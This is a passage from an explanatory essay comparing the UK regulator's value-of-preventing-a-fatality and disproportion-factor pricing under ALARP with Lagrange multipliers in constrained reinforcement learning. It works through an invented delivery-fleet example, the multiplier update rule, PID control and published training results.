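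The result also depends on whether a financial gain counts as a benefit or is deducted from the cost, because the DF multiplies only benefits. Suppose a measure costs £100,000, prevents £10,000 of expected harm to people and £30,000 of expected damage to the plant, and the DF is 5. HSE normally deducts avoided damage from the cost, which leaves a net cost of £70,000. This is seven times the benefit, so the company may refuse. But if the plant itself has a safety function, such as treating hazardous waste, HSE says the company might need to count the avoided cost of restoring it as a benefit. If it does, the cost is two and a half times the benefit, and the company has to act.

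HSE will not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, because it wants to hold all companies to the same standard. Similarly, the ORR says a company should take a precaution if the cost is proportionate for one piece of equipment, even if it owns a great many similar pieces and the total bill is large. Companies therefore have a price to meet but no cap on the total they may have to spend.

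### What the price does not decide

Most safety decisions do not involve this calculation. Companies are expected to start with established good practice. HSE says that companies that adopt it do not need to weigh risks and costs explicitly, because those were considered when the practice was established, though they still have the legal duty to do so. Common practice in an industry does not automatically count as good practice. The Office of Rail and Road's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) describes the same approach on the railways, where companies mostly follow standards and good practice, and cost-benefit analysis helps in novel or complex cases.

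A recent letter from the same regulator suggests that these calculations may be rare. Godfrey and Hines (2026), in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, report that Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, introduced a cost-benefit tool in July 2025 and had used it for three recommendations from accident investigators. One followed a collision at Salisbury and concerned equipment that helps stop trains from passing signals at danger. Network Rail decided that changing its existing equipment was not reasonably practicable and would not address the slippery rails identified in the investigation. It accepted the recommendations on managing trees and other vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. Those measures would have passed with a DF of 1, so the DF did not affect the decision to accept them.

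A company's arithmetic is never enough on its own. HSE says the result cannot override a statutory duty, justify an intolerable risk or excuse poor engineering. A company also cannot use it to argue against good practice, unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. For example, a company could not make an intolerably dangerous plant acceptable by showing that every remaining safety measure cost more than £24m per death prevented.

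The rule for choosing between measures also departs from ordinary pricing. HSE tells companies to compare each option with the present situation and choose the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose option A costs £100,000 and brings £100,000 of benefit, option B costs £440,000 and brings £110,000, and the DF is 5. The company should choose B, because it leaves less risk and its cost is four times its benefit, which is within the limit. Yet moving from A to B costs £340,000 for only £10,000 more benefit, a ratio of 34. Read literally, the guidance applies the price to the whole change from the present situation, so moving from one option to a safer one can cost far more per death avoided than VPF × DF.

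For a new installation, where the cost of safety is hard to separate from the cost of building, HSE has the company start instead from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as current good practice, and ask what more it should do. If A were that option, B would fail the test, so the same two measures can get different results depending on what the company compares them with.

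### Disputes over the VPF

The main objection to the VPF is that survey answers are unstable. In earlier work from the same research programme as the 1999 study, Beattie, Covey and colleagues (1998) found that people's answers often varied too little with the size of the safety improvement, which makes it hard to derive a rate from them. Someone who offers £20 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and £20 to remove a risk of 3 in 100,000 has a VPF of £2m by the first answer and about £670,000 by the second.

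The questions about injuries and treatments were meant to avoid this problem, but multiplying answers together also multiplies their errors. In the invented example above, if the respondent would really accept a risk of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 200, the value falls from £2m to £1m. Thomas and Vaughan (2015) argued that the 1999 method was unsound and that its sample, fewer than 200 people, was too small to support a national figure. Members of the original team rejected the criticism in a published reply.

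Defenders of surveys can fairly say that people struggle with unfamiliar questions, but that their scattered answers may still have a useful average. This is a good reply to concerns about random error, which a larger sample would reduce. It is a weaker reply to the finding about the size of the improvement, because a larger sample will not correct the error if most people make the same kind of mistake. Defenders can also point out that without surveys, officials would still have to put some value on safety, and would know less about whether the public shared it.

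Philip Thomas and colleagues have proposed an alternative, the J-value, which does without survey questions about small risks. It starts from an index of the quality of life that combines average income G with remaining life expectancy X:

$$Q=G^{a}X$$

A safety measure lowers G because people pay for it, and raises X because they live longer. The most that people should pay is the amount that leaves Q unchanged, which for small changes means

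$$\frac{\text{income given up}}{G}=\frac{1}{a}\times\frac{\text{life expectancy gained}}{X}$$

The J-value is the actual cost of the measure divided by this maximum, so a J-value above 1 means the measure costs too much. If a were 0.2, a measure that lengthened remaining life by 1% would justify giving up 5% of income.

The method is attractive because income and life expectancy come from published statistics, but supporters have to infer the exponent a from economic behaviour, such as how people divide their time between work and leisure. If a were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the justified spending would double. The method therefore replaces doubtful answers about risk with an assumption that supporters must also justify, namely that people's choices about work reflect how they value a longer life.

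The two methods also differ in how they account for age. The J-value counts years of life, so it justifies spending more to protect a 30-year-old than an 80-year-old from the same risk, while the VPF is the same for both. Surveys and economic statistics cannot settle whether this is a strength or a defect of the VPF.

The Department for Transport's *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) cites a scoping study which found that the official values for life and health need updating. The department plans to commission new research with academics and other parts of government to re-estimate both the VPF and the value of a year of life. The yearly uprating assumes that the value people put on safety grows in line with their incomes, so it does not capture any change in their attitude to risk since the 1990s.

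A new VPF would change every price HSE calculates, but probably by less than the choice of DF does. Doubling the VPF would double the regulator's price, whereas moving from a DF of 2 to 10 multiplies it by five. The DF is not based on a survey, so the regulator's price is at least partly a convention.

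## When the two prices agree and when they part

Even if the regulator's price is partly a convention, a company can compare it with a multiplier, and the two can be equal:

$$\lambda^*=VPF\times DF$$

For the two prices to agree, both sides must measure the same thing, which mostly takes careful accounting. The developer must also have chosen one particular budget, which is much harder.

### Pounds per expected death

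The two prices can agree only if the reward is measured in money and counts only the duty-holder's own gains and losses. HSE counts the costs that the duty-holder bears, but not costs to members of the public. Suppose that switching from Medium to Slow costs the delivery company £1.2m a year in profit and its customers another £0.6m a year because parcels arrive late. If the reward includes both losses, λ* at a budget of 0.15 is £18m per expected death, while HSE would put the same switch at £12m.

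The cost signal has to cover the same harms as the regulator's benefits. HSE counts injuries and ill health as well as deaths, and it doubles the value of a death from cancer. In its 2003 values, a permanently incapacitating injury counts for about 15% of a death. If slower driving prevents four such injuries for every death, a cost signal that counts only deaths gives a multiplier of £12m, but the company is paying about £7.4m to prevent each death or the equivalent in injuries.

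Some of the deaths may also happen away from the vehicle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes driverless taxis that stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by driverless taxis, though nobody definitively showed that any of them harmed a person. HSE's guidance requires a company that moves a risk onto other people to deduct it from the benefit if it comes from the same hazard, and to reduce it separately if it comes from a different one. A cost signal that counts only collisions neither deducts the transferred risk nor reduces it.

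The time periods also have to match. If the developer records profit per day and deaths per year, λ* comes out 365 times too small. Discounting is harder to reconcile, because HSE discounts safety benefits at 1.5% and costs at 3.5%. Over 25 years, £1 of benefit a year is worth about £20.70 today, and £1 of cost a year about £16.50. A steady yearly cost can therefore be about 26% higher before the company may refuse it, which raises a price of £6m to about £7.5m.

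Reinforcement learning often uses one discount factor for both reward and cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) set it to 0.99 per step in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a step lasted one second, a collision an hour away would count for practically nothing, whereas at HSE's rate a death a year away keeps about 98.5% of its weight.

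### The one budget that makes them equal

The invented fleet meets all these conditions, but its multiplier still ranges from zero at a budget of 0.60 to £100m at a budget of 0.06. Adjusting the budget is the only way to make the multiplier match the regulator's price.

Let P stand for VPF × DF. A company that took every measure costing up to P per expected death would end up with the policy that has the highest profit after a charge of P for each expected death. ALARP does not actually charge companies for the deaths that remain, but it asks for the same measures as such a charge would. Where the return-cost frontier is smooth, its slope at this policy is P. If the policy causes d_P expected deaths and the developer sets the budget at d_P, then

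$$\lambda^*=F'(d_P)=P$$

because the multiplier is the slope of the frontier at the budget.

The table applies this to the fleet, using a round VPF of £2m. It shows yearly profit minus the charge for expected deaths, in millions of pounds.

| Mode | Expected deaths a year | DF 1 (£2m) | DF 3 (£6m) | DF 10 (£20m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.50 | **9.0** | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 8.7 | **7.9** | 5.1 |
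| Slow | 0.10 | 7.7 | 7.3 | **5.9** |
| Crawl | 0.05 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

A DF of 1 selects Fast, a DF of 3 selects Medium and a DF of 10 selects Slow. To match a DF of 3, the developer therefore needs a budget of exactly 0.20. The frontier has a corner there, so many multipliers fit, including the regulator's price of £6m. At a budget of 0.19 the multiplier is £12m, twice the regulator's price, and at 0.21 it is £3m, half that price.

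A developer could arrive at 0.20 deliberately only by knowing both the regulator's price and the frontier, and the multiplier would then only reproduce that price. If the budget were based on something else, such as a competitor's safety record, a match between the multiplier and the regulator's price would be a coincidence.

The economist Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), gives the general form of this result. A planner wants some quantity q of a good that brings benefits B(q) and costs C(q). With full knowledge of both, the planner can either order the best quantity q* or announce the price p* and let producers respond, with the same outcome, because

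$$B'(q^*)=C'(q^*)=p^*$$

For the fleet, q is the number of expected deaths avoided, C is the profit given up and B is the value of avoiding those deaths. The regulator's price is an estimate of B′, increased by the DF. The multiplier is C′ at the quantity the budget requires. Weitzman's planner chooses the quantity by comparing B′ with C′, but a developer can choose a budget without considering B.

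The equality also depends on the frontier having no dents. Weitzman notes that without the usual convexity assumptions, there may be no price that leads producers to a given quantity. Suppose the company must use one mode all year and has a fifth, Steady, which earns £8.3m with 0.15 expected deaths. A budget of 0.15 expected deaths selects Steady, but no price does. At £12m per death, Steady scores £6.5m after the charge, while Medium and Slow both score £6.7m. At any other price, either Medium or Slow beats Steady by more.

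Because λ* is a marginal price, the regulator has to judge each step separately, as the table does. HSE's rule of comparing options with the present situation can give a different answer. For a company that now runs Fast, switching to Slow costs £2.1m and avoids 0.40 expected deaths, or £5.25m per death avoided. With a DF of 3, the company would have to choose Slow instead of Medium, and with a DF of 10 it would have to choose Crawl, at about £15.8m per death avoided. A company that already runs Medium could refuse to switch to either Slow or Crawl under a DF of 3. The regulator's demands can depend on where a company starts, unlike λ*, which depends only on the frontier and the budget.

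### From a budget to a disproportion factor

Dividing a multiplier by the VPF gives the DF that would justify the last step towards the budget. For the fleet, the implied DF is 1.5 at a budget of 0.30, 6 at 0.15 and 50 at 0.06. Using the 2023 VPF of £2.41m instead of £2m lowers these to about 1.2, 5 and 41.

If the implied DF is below the regulator's, the company has stopped reducing risk too soon. With a budget of 0.30, for example, it runs Fast on a third of its days. Even a DF of 2 would require Medium every day, because switching from Fast to Medium costs £3m per expected death avoided, less than the £4m the regulator's price would be.

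An implied DF above the regulator's means that the company is doing more than the law requires. A DF of 50 is five times the highest that HSE thinks likely for the company's chemical plant, so an inspector is unlikely to demand the measures behind it. The company may still take them, since ALARP sets only a minimum. But the directors should at least ask whether spending £100m per expected death prevented would save more people somewhere else.

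### When the budget is slack

At a budget of 0.60, the multiplier is zero. A DF of 3 would still require Medium, because switching from Fast costs £3m per expected death avoided, which is half the regulator's price.

When the multiplier is zero, the Lagrangian does not reward safety improvements, even those that leave profit unchanged. Suppose a software change would reduce expected deaths in Fast from 0.50 to 0.40 without affecting profit. Any positive price would give the new version a higher score, but under this budget the Lagrangian scores both versions the same, so training does not favour the safer one.

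Ray and colleagues prefer constrained reinforcement learning to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trades off several objectives without a threshold. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost signal no longer makes the system "meaningfully or usefully safer". The budget marks that point, so they would not see a multiplier of zero as a defect. Spoor and colleagues repeat the argument for constraints in their study of multipliers.

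The argument works for many engineering limits. If a robot arm can reach one metre, keeping people two metres away protects them, and a third metre adds little. Expected deaths have no level below which further reductions add little. Reducing them from 0.20 to 0.10 prevents as many deaths as reducing them from 0.60 to 0.50, although it may cost far more.

UK law doesn't recognise a saturation point for risk to life either. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lets HSE, when setting priorities, take no further action against a company whose risk is already "broadly acceptable" if only a small reduction remains possible. This discretion concerns how HSE uses its resources, and the company still has a legal duty to reduce the risk.

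The scoring rules in Ray and colleagues' own benchmark are also hard to reconcile with saturation. When two agents both meet the budget and earn the same return, the one with the lower average cost during training ranks higher. Ray and colleagues reject measures that count only the excess over the threshold, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. That is a good reason, and it applies equally to agents that have finished training.

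ALARP also stops requiring further safety measures at some point, as defenders of saturation could reply, but where it stops depends on what the next measure costs. If the delivery company could cheaply halve its remaining deaths, ALARP would require it to do so, while a slack budget would not.

### When safety becomes cheaper

Suppose better route planning lets Slow earn £8.6m instead of £7.9m, while the other modes stay the same. Moving from Medium to Slow then costs £5m per expected death avoided instead of £12m.

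| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| λ* at a budget of 0.15 | £12m | £5m |
| Profit at a budget of 0.15 | £8.50m | £8.85m |
| Mode selected by a £6m price | Medium | Slow |
| Expected deaths at a £6m price | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Profit at a £6m price | £9.1m | £8.6m |

Under the budget, the company keeps all of the gain as profit and expected deaths stay the same. Under the price, expected deaths fall by half and the company earns £0.5m less than before the improvement. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) describes the same contrast in general terms. A fixed price holds marginal cost steady and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity does the reverse.

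The implied DF has dropped from 6 to 2.5 even though nobody at the company has changed their mind, so someone who saw only the multipliers might wrongly conclude that the company cared less than half as much about deaths as it used to. The direction of the change also depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.06, the same improvement raises λ* from £100m to £114m, because switching from Slow to Crawl now gives up more profit.

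ALARP is meant to require more safety as safety becomes cheaper. HSE says good practice may change when innovation improves control or reduces its cost, and it expects companies to keep their practice under review. A developer who wants a safety budget to adjust in the same way has to tighten it by hand each time safety requires giving up less reward. A falling multiplier is a useful signal to do this if someone is monitoring it.

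### Measures the agent cannot choose

A sensor that costs £0.4m a year and prevents 0.10 expected deaths when the fleet runs Medium costs £4m per expected death avoided. A company that prices an expected death at £6m has to buy it. The company will never find this option through training, because the agent can choose how to drive but not what equipment to carry.

The multiplier therefore reflects only the cost of reducing risk by driving differently. At a budget of 0.15, that is £12m per expected death avoided, three times the cost with the sensor. With the sensor fitted, the fleet could run Medium every day, earn £8.7m and cause 0.10 expected deaths. It would make £0.2m more profit than under its best plan without the sensor and leave a third of the risk budget unused.

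The regulator considers a much wider set of options. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* defines design to include equipment, processes, the way people use them, and the mode of operation. It recommends that companies start with the safest practicable option and work down until they reach one they cannot show to be unreasonable. For a company that runs Medium and faces a £6m price, the first option is Crawl, which is unreasonable because it costs about £41m per expected death avoided. Slow and the sensor would leave the same level of risk as each other, but only the sensor is cheap enough to be required.

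The developer could fix this by training a second agent with the sensor installed and putting both agents' results on one frontier. The multiplier at 0.15 would then fall to £4m. The combined frontier would still cover only the options somebody thought to include. HSE finds it hard to see how a company could show that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable without mentioning the options it rejected, and a multiplier does not record those.

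A high multiplier is still useful here as a reason to look for safety measures outside the agent's control. If the multiplier is £12m per expected death, any such measure that costs less per expected death prevented would probably let the company meet its budget with more profit.

### When the level of risk changes

HSE's disproportion factor (DF) rises with the level of risk. The optimal multiplier, λ*, instead rises as the permitted risk falls, because a company uses its cheapest ways of reducing risk first and each further reduction costs more.

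Suppose a regulator set a DF of 10 for a fleet with more than 0.30 expected deaths a year and a DF of 3 for a safer one. With a VPF of £2m, a company running Fast would face a price of £20m, while the step to Medium would cost only £3m per expected death avoided. At Medium, the price would drop to £6m and the next step would cost £12m, so the company could stop there. As risk falls, the regulator's price falls and the cost of the next step rises, so the two prices can cross at only one level of risk.

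The two prices are also based on different measures of risk. HSE assesses the danger to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, whereas the cost signal adds up deaths across everyone. If a fleet causes 0.20 expected deaths a year in a town of 200,000, each resident faces an average risk of one in a million. If it causes the same number in a town of 2,000, the average risk is one in 10,000, and HSE would expect a higher DF. With the Sizewell factors and a VPF of £2m, the price could be £4m in the first town and £20m in the second. The multiplier would be the same in both if the frontiers were the same.

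In simulations, the slope can change quickly within a single task. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, and repeated each run ten times. In one navigation task, return fell sharply when cost dropped below about 20, but extra cost above that level added little return. In another, return changed at a fairly even rate throughout. They conclude that you cannot tell how restrictive a cost limit is from the limit alone.

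Spoor and colleagues' results don't always follow the theory. For a simulated hopping robot, the curve was steep at costs below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier over all policies is concave, so it cannot become steeper as the permitted cost rises. The trained agents may have missed the best policies in the middle of the range. The researchers suspect that smoothing over widely varying runs caused some of the irregularities for this robot.

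### Fixing the risk or fixing the price

The choice between fixing the risk and fixing the price matters only if the planner might be wrong about the costs. Weitzman asks which does better when the planner must choose a price or a quantity before learning the true costs. His approximate answer for the advantage of a price is

$$\Delta\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,\big(B''+C''\big)$$

Here σ² is the mean squared error in the planner's estimate of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. A price does better than a quantity when marginal benefit changes more slowly than marginal cost, and worse when marginal benefit changes faster. In his 2018 paper, Weitzman says later extensions have largely preserved this result.

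The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is the same for every expected death avoided, so with a fixed disproportion factor (DF), marginal benefit is constant and B″ is zero. On that assumption, fixing the price is better. If the DF rises with risk, the case for fixing the price is weaker, because each further reduction in risk is worth less as the fleet becomes safer.

A limit does better if harm rises abruptly at some point. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Ray and colleagues' saturation argument has the same structure, since they treat additional safety as valuable up to the threshold and nearly worthless beyond it. If they are right about this, a budget is the right tool.

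The fleet example illustrates both cases. Suppose a regulator has to act before knowing whether Slow will earn £7.9m or £8.6m, and thinks the two are equally likely. The table gives average profit minus the value of the expected deaths.

| Value of each expected death | Best fixed price | Best fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| £6m at every level of risk | £7.95m | £7.90m |
| £2m up to 0.15 a year, £20m above that | £8.10m | £8.38m |

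In the first row, the best price is £6m and the best limit is 0.20. The price is better by £50,000 a year because under it the company switches to Slow if Slow turns out to be cheap. In the second row, the best limit is 0.15, which keeps the company out of the range where deaths count for £20m. No single price can do this reliably, because the company jumps from Medium to Slow as the price rises. The limit is better by about £275,000 a year.

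In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about benefits harms a fixed price and a limit equally, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. Disputes over the VPF surveys are therefore not, on their own, a reason to prefer either one. If safety tends to cost most when it is most valuable, the case for a limit is stronger, because companies facing a fixed price would cut back on safety at those times.

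A price has another advantage when a regulator oversees companies whose costs differ. Suppose every fleet has the same limit, but one has a multiplier of £3m and another £12m. Tightening the first fleet's limit by 0.01 and loosening the second's by 0.01 would raise their combined profit by £90,000 a year without adding any expected deaths. Under a common price, the companies make such adjustments automatically.

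People near the fleet with the looser limit might reasonably object, though, because they would face more danger so that a company elsewhere could have lower costs. Koopman and Widen argue that the total risk is not enough to determine whether a driverless vehicle is acceptably safe, partly because it matters who bears that risk. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents, 11 of them near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with unusually many emergency calls.

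Compliance is hard to check under either a price or a limit, because nobody can observe expected deaths directly. A fleet that exactly met a limit of 0.15 expected deaths a year would kill someone about once every seven years. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have about a 40% chance of going three years without a death, assuming deaths occur independently at a steady rate. Weitzman describes a similar problem with open-pit mines, where it is hard or impossible to measure the pollutant that seeps into the ground but fairly simple to enforce the use of a cleaner technology. Similarly, an inspector can check in an afternoon whether the delivery vehicles have the sensor.

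## What training leaves in the multiplier

A trained agent's log usually records the multiplier, but the last entry is not necessarily λ*. During training, an update rule adjusts the multiplier to keep the agent's cost near the budget. The logged value also depends on when training stopped, how fast the rule could change the multiplier and how the software scaled reward against cost.

### The update, round by round

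Most Lagrangian methods alternate between two steps. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, then the software estimates the policy's expected cost and changes λ by

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\big[\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big]_+$$

Here k counts the rounds, η is the step size, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. The change in λ is proportional to the gap between cost and budget. The rule is gradient descent on the ceiling g(λ), because the slope of g at λ is d minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ.

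Suppose the delivery company applies this rule with a budget of 0.15 expected deaths, a starting charge of £0.2m per death and a step size of 100. Each round, the fleet runs whichever mode earns the most after the charge.

| Round | λ (£m per expected death) | Best mode | Deaths above budget | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Fast | +0.35 | +35 |
| 2 | 35.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |
| 3 | 30.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |
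| 4 | 25.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |
| 5 | 20.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |
| 6 | 15.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |
| 7 | 10.2 | Medium | +0.05 | +5 |
| 8 | 15.2 | Slow | −0.05 | −5 |

From round 6 onwards, the charge alternates between £15.2m and £10.2m for ever. It never equals the correct £12m. With a VPF of £2m, a reader of the log would infer a disproportion factor of 7.6 or 5.1, depending on whether the company stopped after an even or an odd round. The correct factor is 6.

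A step size of 10 narrows the range to between £11.7m and £12.2m, but the fleet then spends its first 18 rounds over budget. The reason is visible if one adds up the updates. As long as λ never hits zero,

$$\lambda_K=\lambda_0+\eta\sum_{k<K}\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

so the multiplier is its starting value plus η times the running total of past excesses. Under this rule λ can rise from zero to £12m only if the agent goes over budget by a total of 12/η, net of any rounds under budget. That is harmless in a simulator. On real streets, a smaller step size would buy a more precise price with more deaths.

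### Oscillation and PID control

The fleet in the table switches to the best mode immediately, but a neural network changes only a little in each round. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* points out that λ can therefore drift away from λ* even if it starts there. The agent is still learning to earn reward, and the pressure this puts on cost changes as the agent improves.

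The delay also makes the multiplier swing. A simplified model shows how. Let e be the excess over the budget, and suppose that e falls at a rate b(λ − λ*) when λ is above its correct value and rises when λ is below it. If λ changes at a rate K_I e, then

$$\frac{d^2\lambda}{dt^2}=-K_I\,b\,(\lambda-\lambda^*)$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring. λ keeps rising for as long as the agent is over budget, so by the time cost has come down to the limit, λ is at its highest. It then pushes cost well below the limit before it falls far enough to let cost rise again. Control engineers call this integral control, because λ depends on the accumulated error, and cost and multiplier run a quarter of a cycle apart.

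In the model, cost equals the budget exactly when λ is at a peak or a trough, so a developer who stops training when the agent meets its budget records λ at its furthest from λ*. Real training usually has some damping, so the swings may die out, though often slowly. In the PID experiments, the traditional method produced oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments.

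Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms that respond to the present instead of the past:

$$\lambda_k=\big[K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\partial_k\big]_+$$

Δ is the current excess, I is the running total of excesses (kept at or above zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, counted as zero if cost fell. The K's are constants that the developer chooses. In the simplified model, the proportional term alone changes the equation to

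$$\frac{d^2\lambda}{dt^2}+K_P\,b\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt}+K_I\,b\,(\lambda-\lambda^*)=0$$

and the middle term is friction. The derivative term reacts when cost is rising, even if the agent is still within budget, so it can prevent some of the overshoot.

In experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations in cost at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. A much larger integral constant also removed them, but it reduced return because λ swung between extremes from one round to the next. The cost curve can therefore be flat even when the multiplier is unstable.

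If a PID-controlled agent settles exactly at its budget, Δ and ∂ are zero and only the accumulated term remains, so λ can settle at the same λ* as before. Until then, the other terms can be much larger. FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, uses default constants of 0.05 for Δ, 0.0005 for the accumulated term and 0.1 for ∂. If an agent has been at its limit with nothing accumulated and one bad batch of episodes raises its cost by 10, λ jumps to 1.505, with only 0.005 coming from the accumulated term. If cost returns to the limit in the next batch, λ drops back to 0.005. Smoothing the measurements, as the PID experiments did, makes such jumps smaller.

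PID control is designed to keep cost at the limit, so none of this is a defect in it. *Responsive Safety* describes λ as a control input and the budget as a setpoint, much like a thermostat's heating level and target temperature. The heating level in the first few minutes partly reflects how cold the house is, but it isn't the price of warmth, and λ early in training is likewise not a reliable price of risk.

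### Start, step and ceiling

The settings in the code matter as much as the update rule. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, which documents a widely copied kind of implementation, gives a budget of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035, with one update per epoch (a batch of experience followed by a round of learning). Its worked example is an agent whose episode cost of 50 is 25 over the budget.

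The plain rule would raise λ from 0.001 to 0.876 in one update. SafePO instead uses Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size. The first step is therefore about 0.035 whether the agent exceeds the limit by 2.5 or by 25, and λ becomes about 0.036. If the excess stays constant, λ takes about 29 epochs to reach 1, so for much of a run its value may mainly reflect how long the agent has been over the limit.

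SafePO then combines two advantages, which estimate how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in the same state. One advantage concerns reward and the other cost:

$$A=\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{1+\lambda}$$

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing very large updates to the network. It shrinks the reward and cost terms equally, so the exchange rate between them doesn't change. At the multiplier's starting value, cost has a weight of about 0.1%, so the agent begins training almost as if there were no cost limit.

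*Lagrangian Methods*, from the OmniSafe library that Spoor and colleagues used, warns that results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Setting either too high can leave the agent with little reward, and setting either too low can let it violate the constraint. Both settings also affect the logged value of λ if training ends before λ has settled. For example, if the budget is slack but λ starts at 1 and falls slowly, the last logged value will be positive even though the correct price is zero.

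A ceiling on λ can hide the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* makes the ceiling optional and sets none by default. If the delivery company capped λ at £10m with a budget of 0.15, the fleet would run Medium every day and cause 0.20 expected deaths, and the logged λ would stay at £10m indefinitely. With a budget of 0.04, which no mode can meet, λ would also end at £10m, so the log would not show whether meeting a limit costs slightly more than the cap or is impossible.

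Any policy that undershoots the budget gives a bound on λ*, and that bound is a sufficient ceiling for the multiplier. A developer who doesn't know the best profit within the budget can use Fast's £10m in its place, which makes the bound from Slow £42m. Deliberately setting the ceiling lower makes it more like the regulator's price, because the agent gives up reward for safety only up to a rate that somebody chose, and exceeds the budget when staying within it would require a higher rate.

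### Changing the units

The exchange rate also depends on how the software processes reward and cost before applying λ. OmniSafe has options to standardise both advantages, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With both options on, it does this for reward but only subtracts the mean for cost, although the two are described as treated the same way in a comment in the same file.

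The difference matters for a price. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward advantage, the agent is trained on

$$\frac{A_r-\bar A_r}{\sigma}-\lambda\,(A_c-\bar A_c)$$

so one unit of cost cancels λσ units of the original reward. A logged λ of 2 means an exchange rate of 1 if σ is 0.5, and of 20 if σ is 10. The software recalculates σ for each batch, so the rate can change while λ stays still. If delivery fees doubled, the true price of avoiding a death would double, but σ would double too and the logged λ could stay the same.

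The PID work introduced a related adjustment deliberately. Its experiments multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 in a simple navigation task with a limit of 25. The best policy is the same in all three cases, but λ* has to rise in proportion to the rewards, so the controller had ten or a hundred times as far to go. To avoid retuning it each time, the method rescales the cost gradient, which is the direction in which the network's parameters would change cost fastest:

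$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r-u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C,\qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

With this rescaling, training was nearly identical across the hundredfold range of rewards. The rescaling is convenient, but it removes the information about reward scale needed to interpret λ as a price.

Dividing the expression by 1 − u gives ∇J_r − λβ∇J_C, so **the exchange rate is λβ**, and λ alone is only part of it. In the ideal case λ contains no price at all. Training stops changing the policy when the two terms balance, that is, when ∇J_r = λβ∇J_C. Taking the length of both sides and substituting for β gives

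$$\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert=\lambda\,\frac{\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}\,\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert=\lambda\,\lVert\nabla J_r\rVert$$

and therefore λ = 1, as long as the gradients are not zero. With exact gradients, a developer would log 1 for a budget that costs almost nothing and 1 for a budget that costs a fortune, and β would absorb the whole difference. Real gradients are noisy estimates and the software smooths β over time, so logged values do vary. But a value near 1 may say more about the rescaling than about the task.

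### What 2,480 training runs found

Spoor and colleagues used this rescaling throughout their study of fixed multipliers. The study's eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot moves around a plane and avoids certain areas or objects. In the other four, a simulated jointed body must move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit.

For each of the eight tasks, they trained with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 and used the results to estimate which one suited each of two cost limits. At each limit, they then compared that fixed multiplier with the plain update and a PID update. They repeated everything ten times, for a total of 8 × (25 + 6) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

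The table gives the selected fixed multiplier and the average cost it produced over the last 5% of training. The other limit is 10 for the first four tasks and 400 for the rest.

| Task | λ* at limit 25 | Cost produced | λ* at other limit | Cost produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 4.75 | 1.07 | 3.91 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 25.48 | 4.67 | 8.49 |
| Button | 4.33 | 14.11 | 7.95 | 11.39 |
| Push | 0.73 | 28.05 | 2.24 | 11.88 |
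| Hopper | 1.11 | 6.31 | 0.07 | 428.91 |
| Walker | 1.19 | 2.96 | 0.53 | 410.22 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 4.82 | 0.79 | 283.79 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 506.27 |

In every task, the tighter limit has the larger multiplier, as the theory requires. The same limit of 25 needs a multiplier between 0.73 and 4.33 depending on the task, so a multiplier that works in one task is a poor guide to the value needed in another. The hopping robot's multiplier of 0.07 lies outside the tested range, so it must be an extrapolation.

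The fixed multipliers often missed their targets. Spoor and colleagues highlight the Circle task, where a multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced a cost of 4.75, and attribute the gap to the smoothing they used to draw the curve. Smoothing probably contributed, but the four speed tasks had similar gaps, with costs between 0.52 and 6.31 at the same limit. In the ant robot's speed task, the average return was −2,602 with the fixed multiplier, compared with 3,387 with the plain update.

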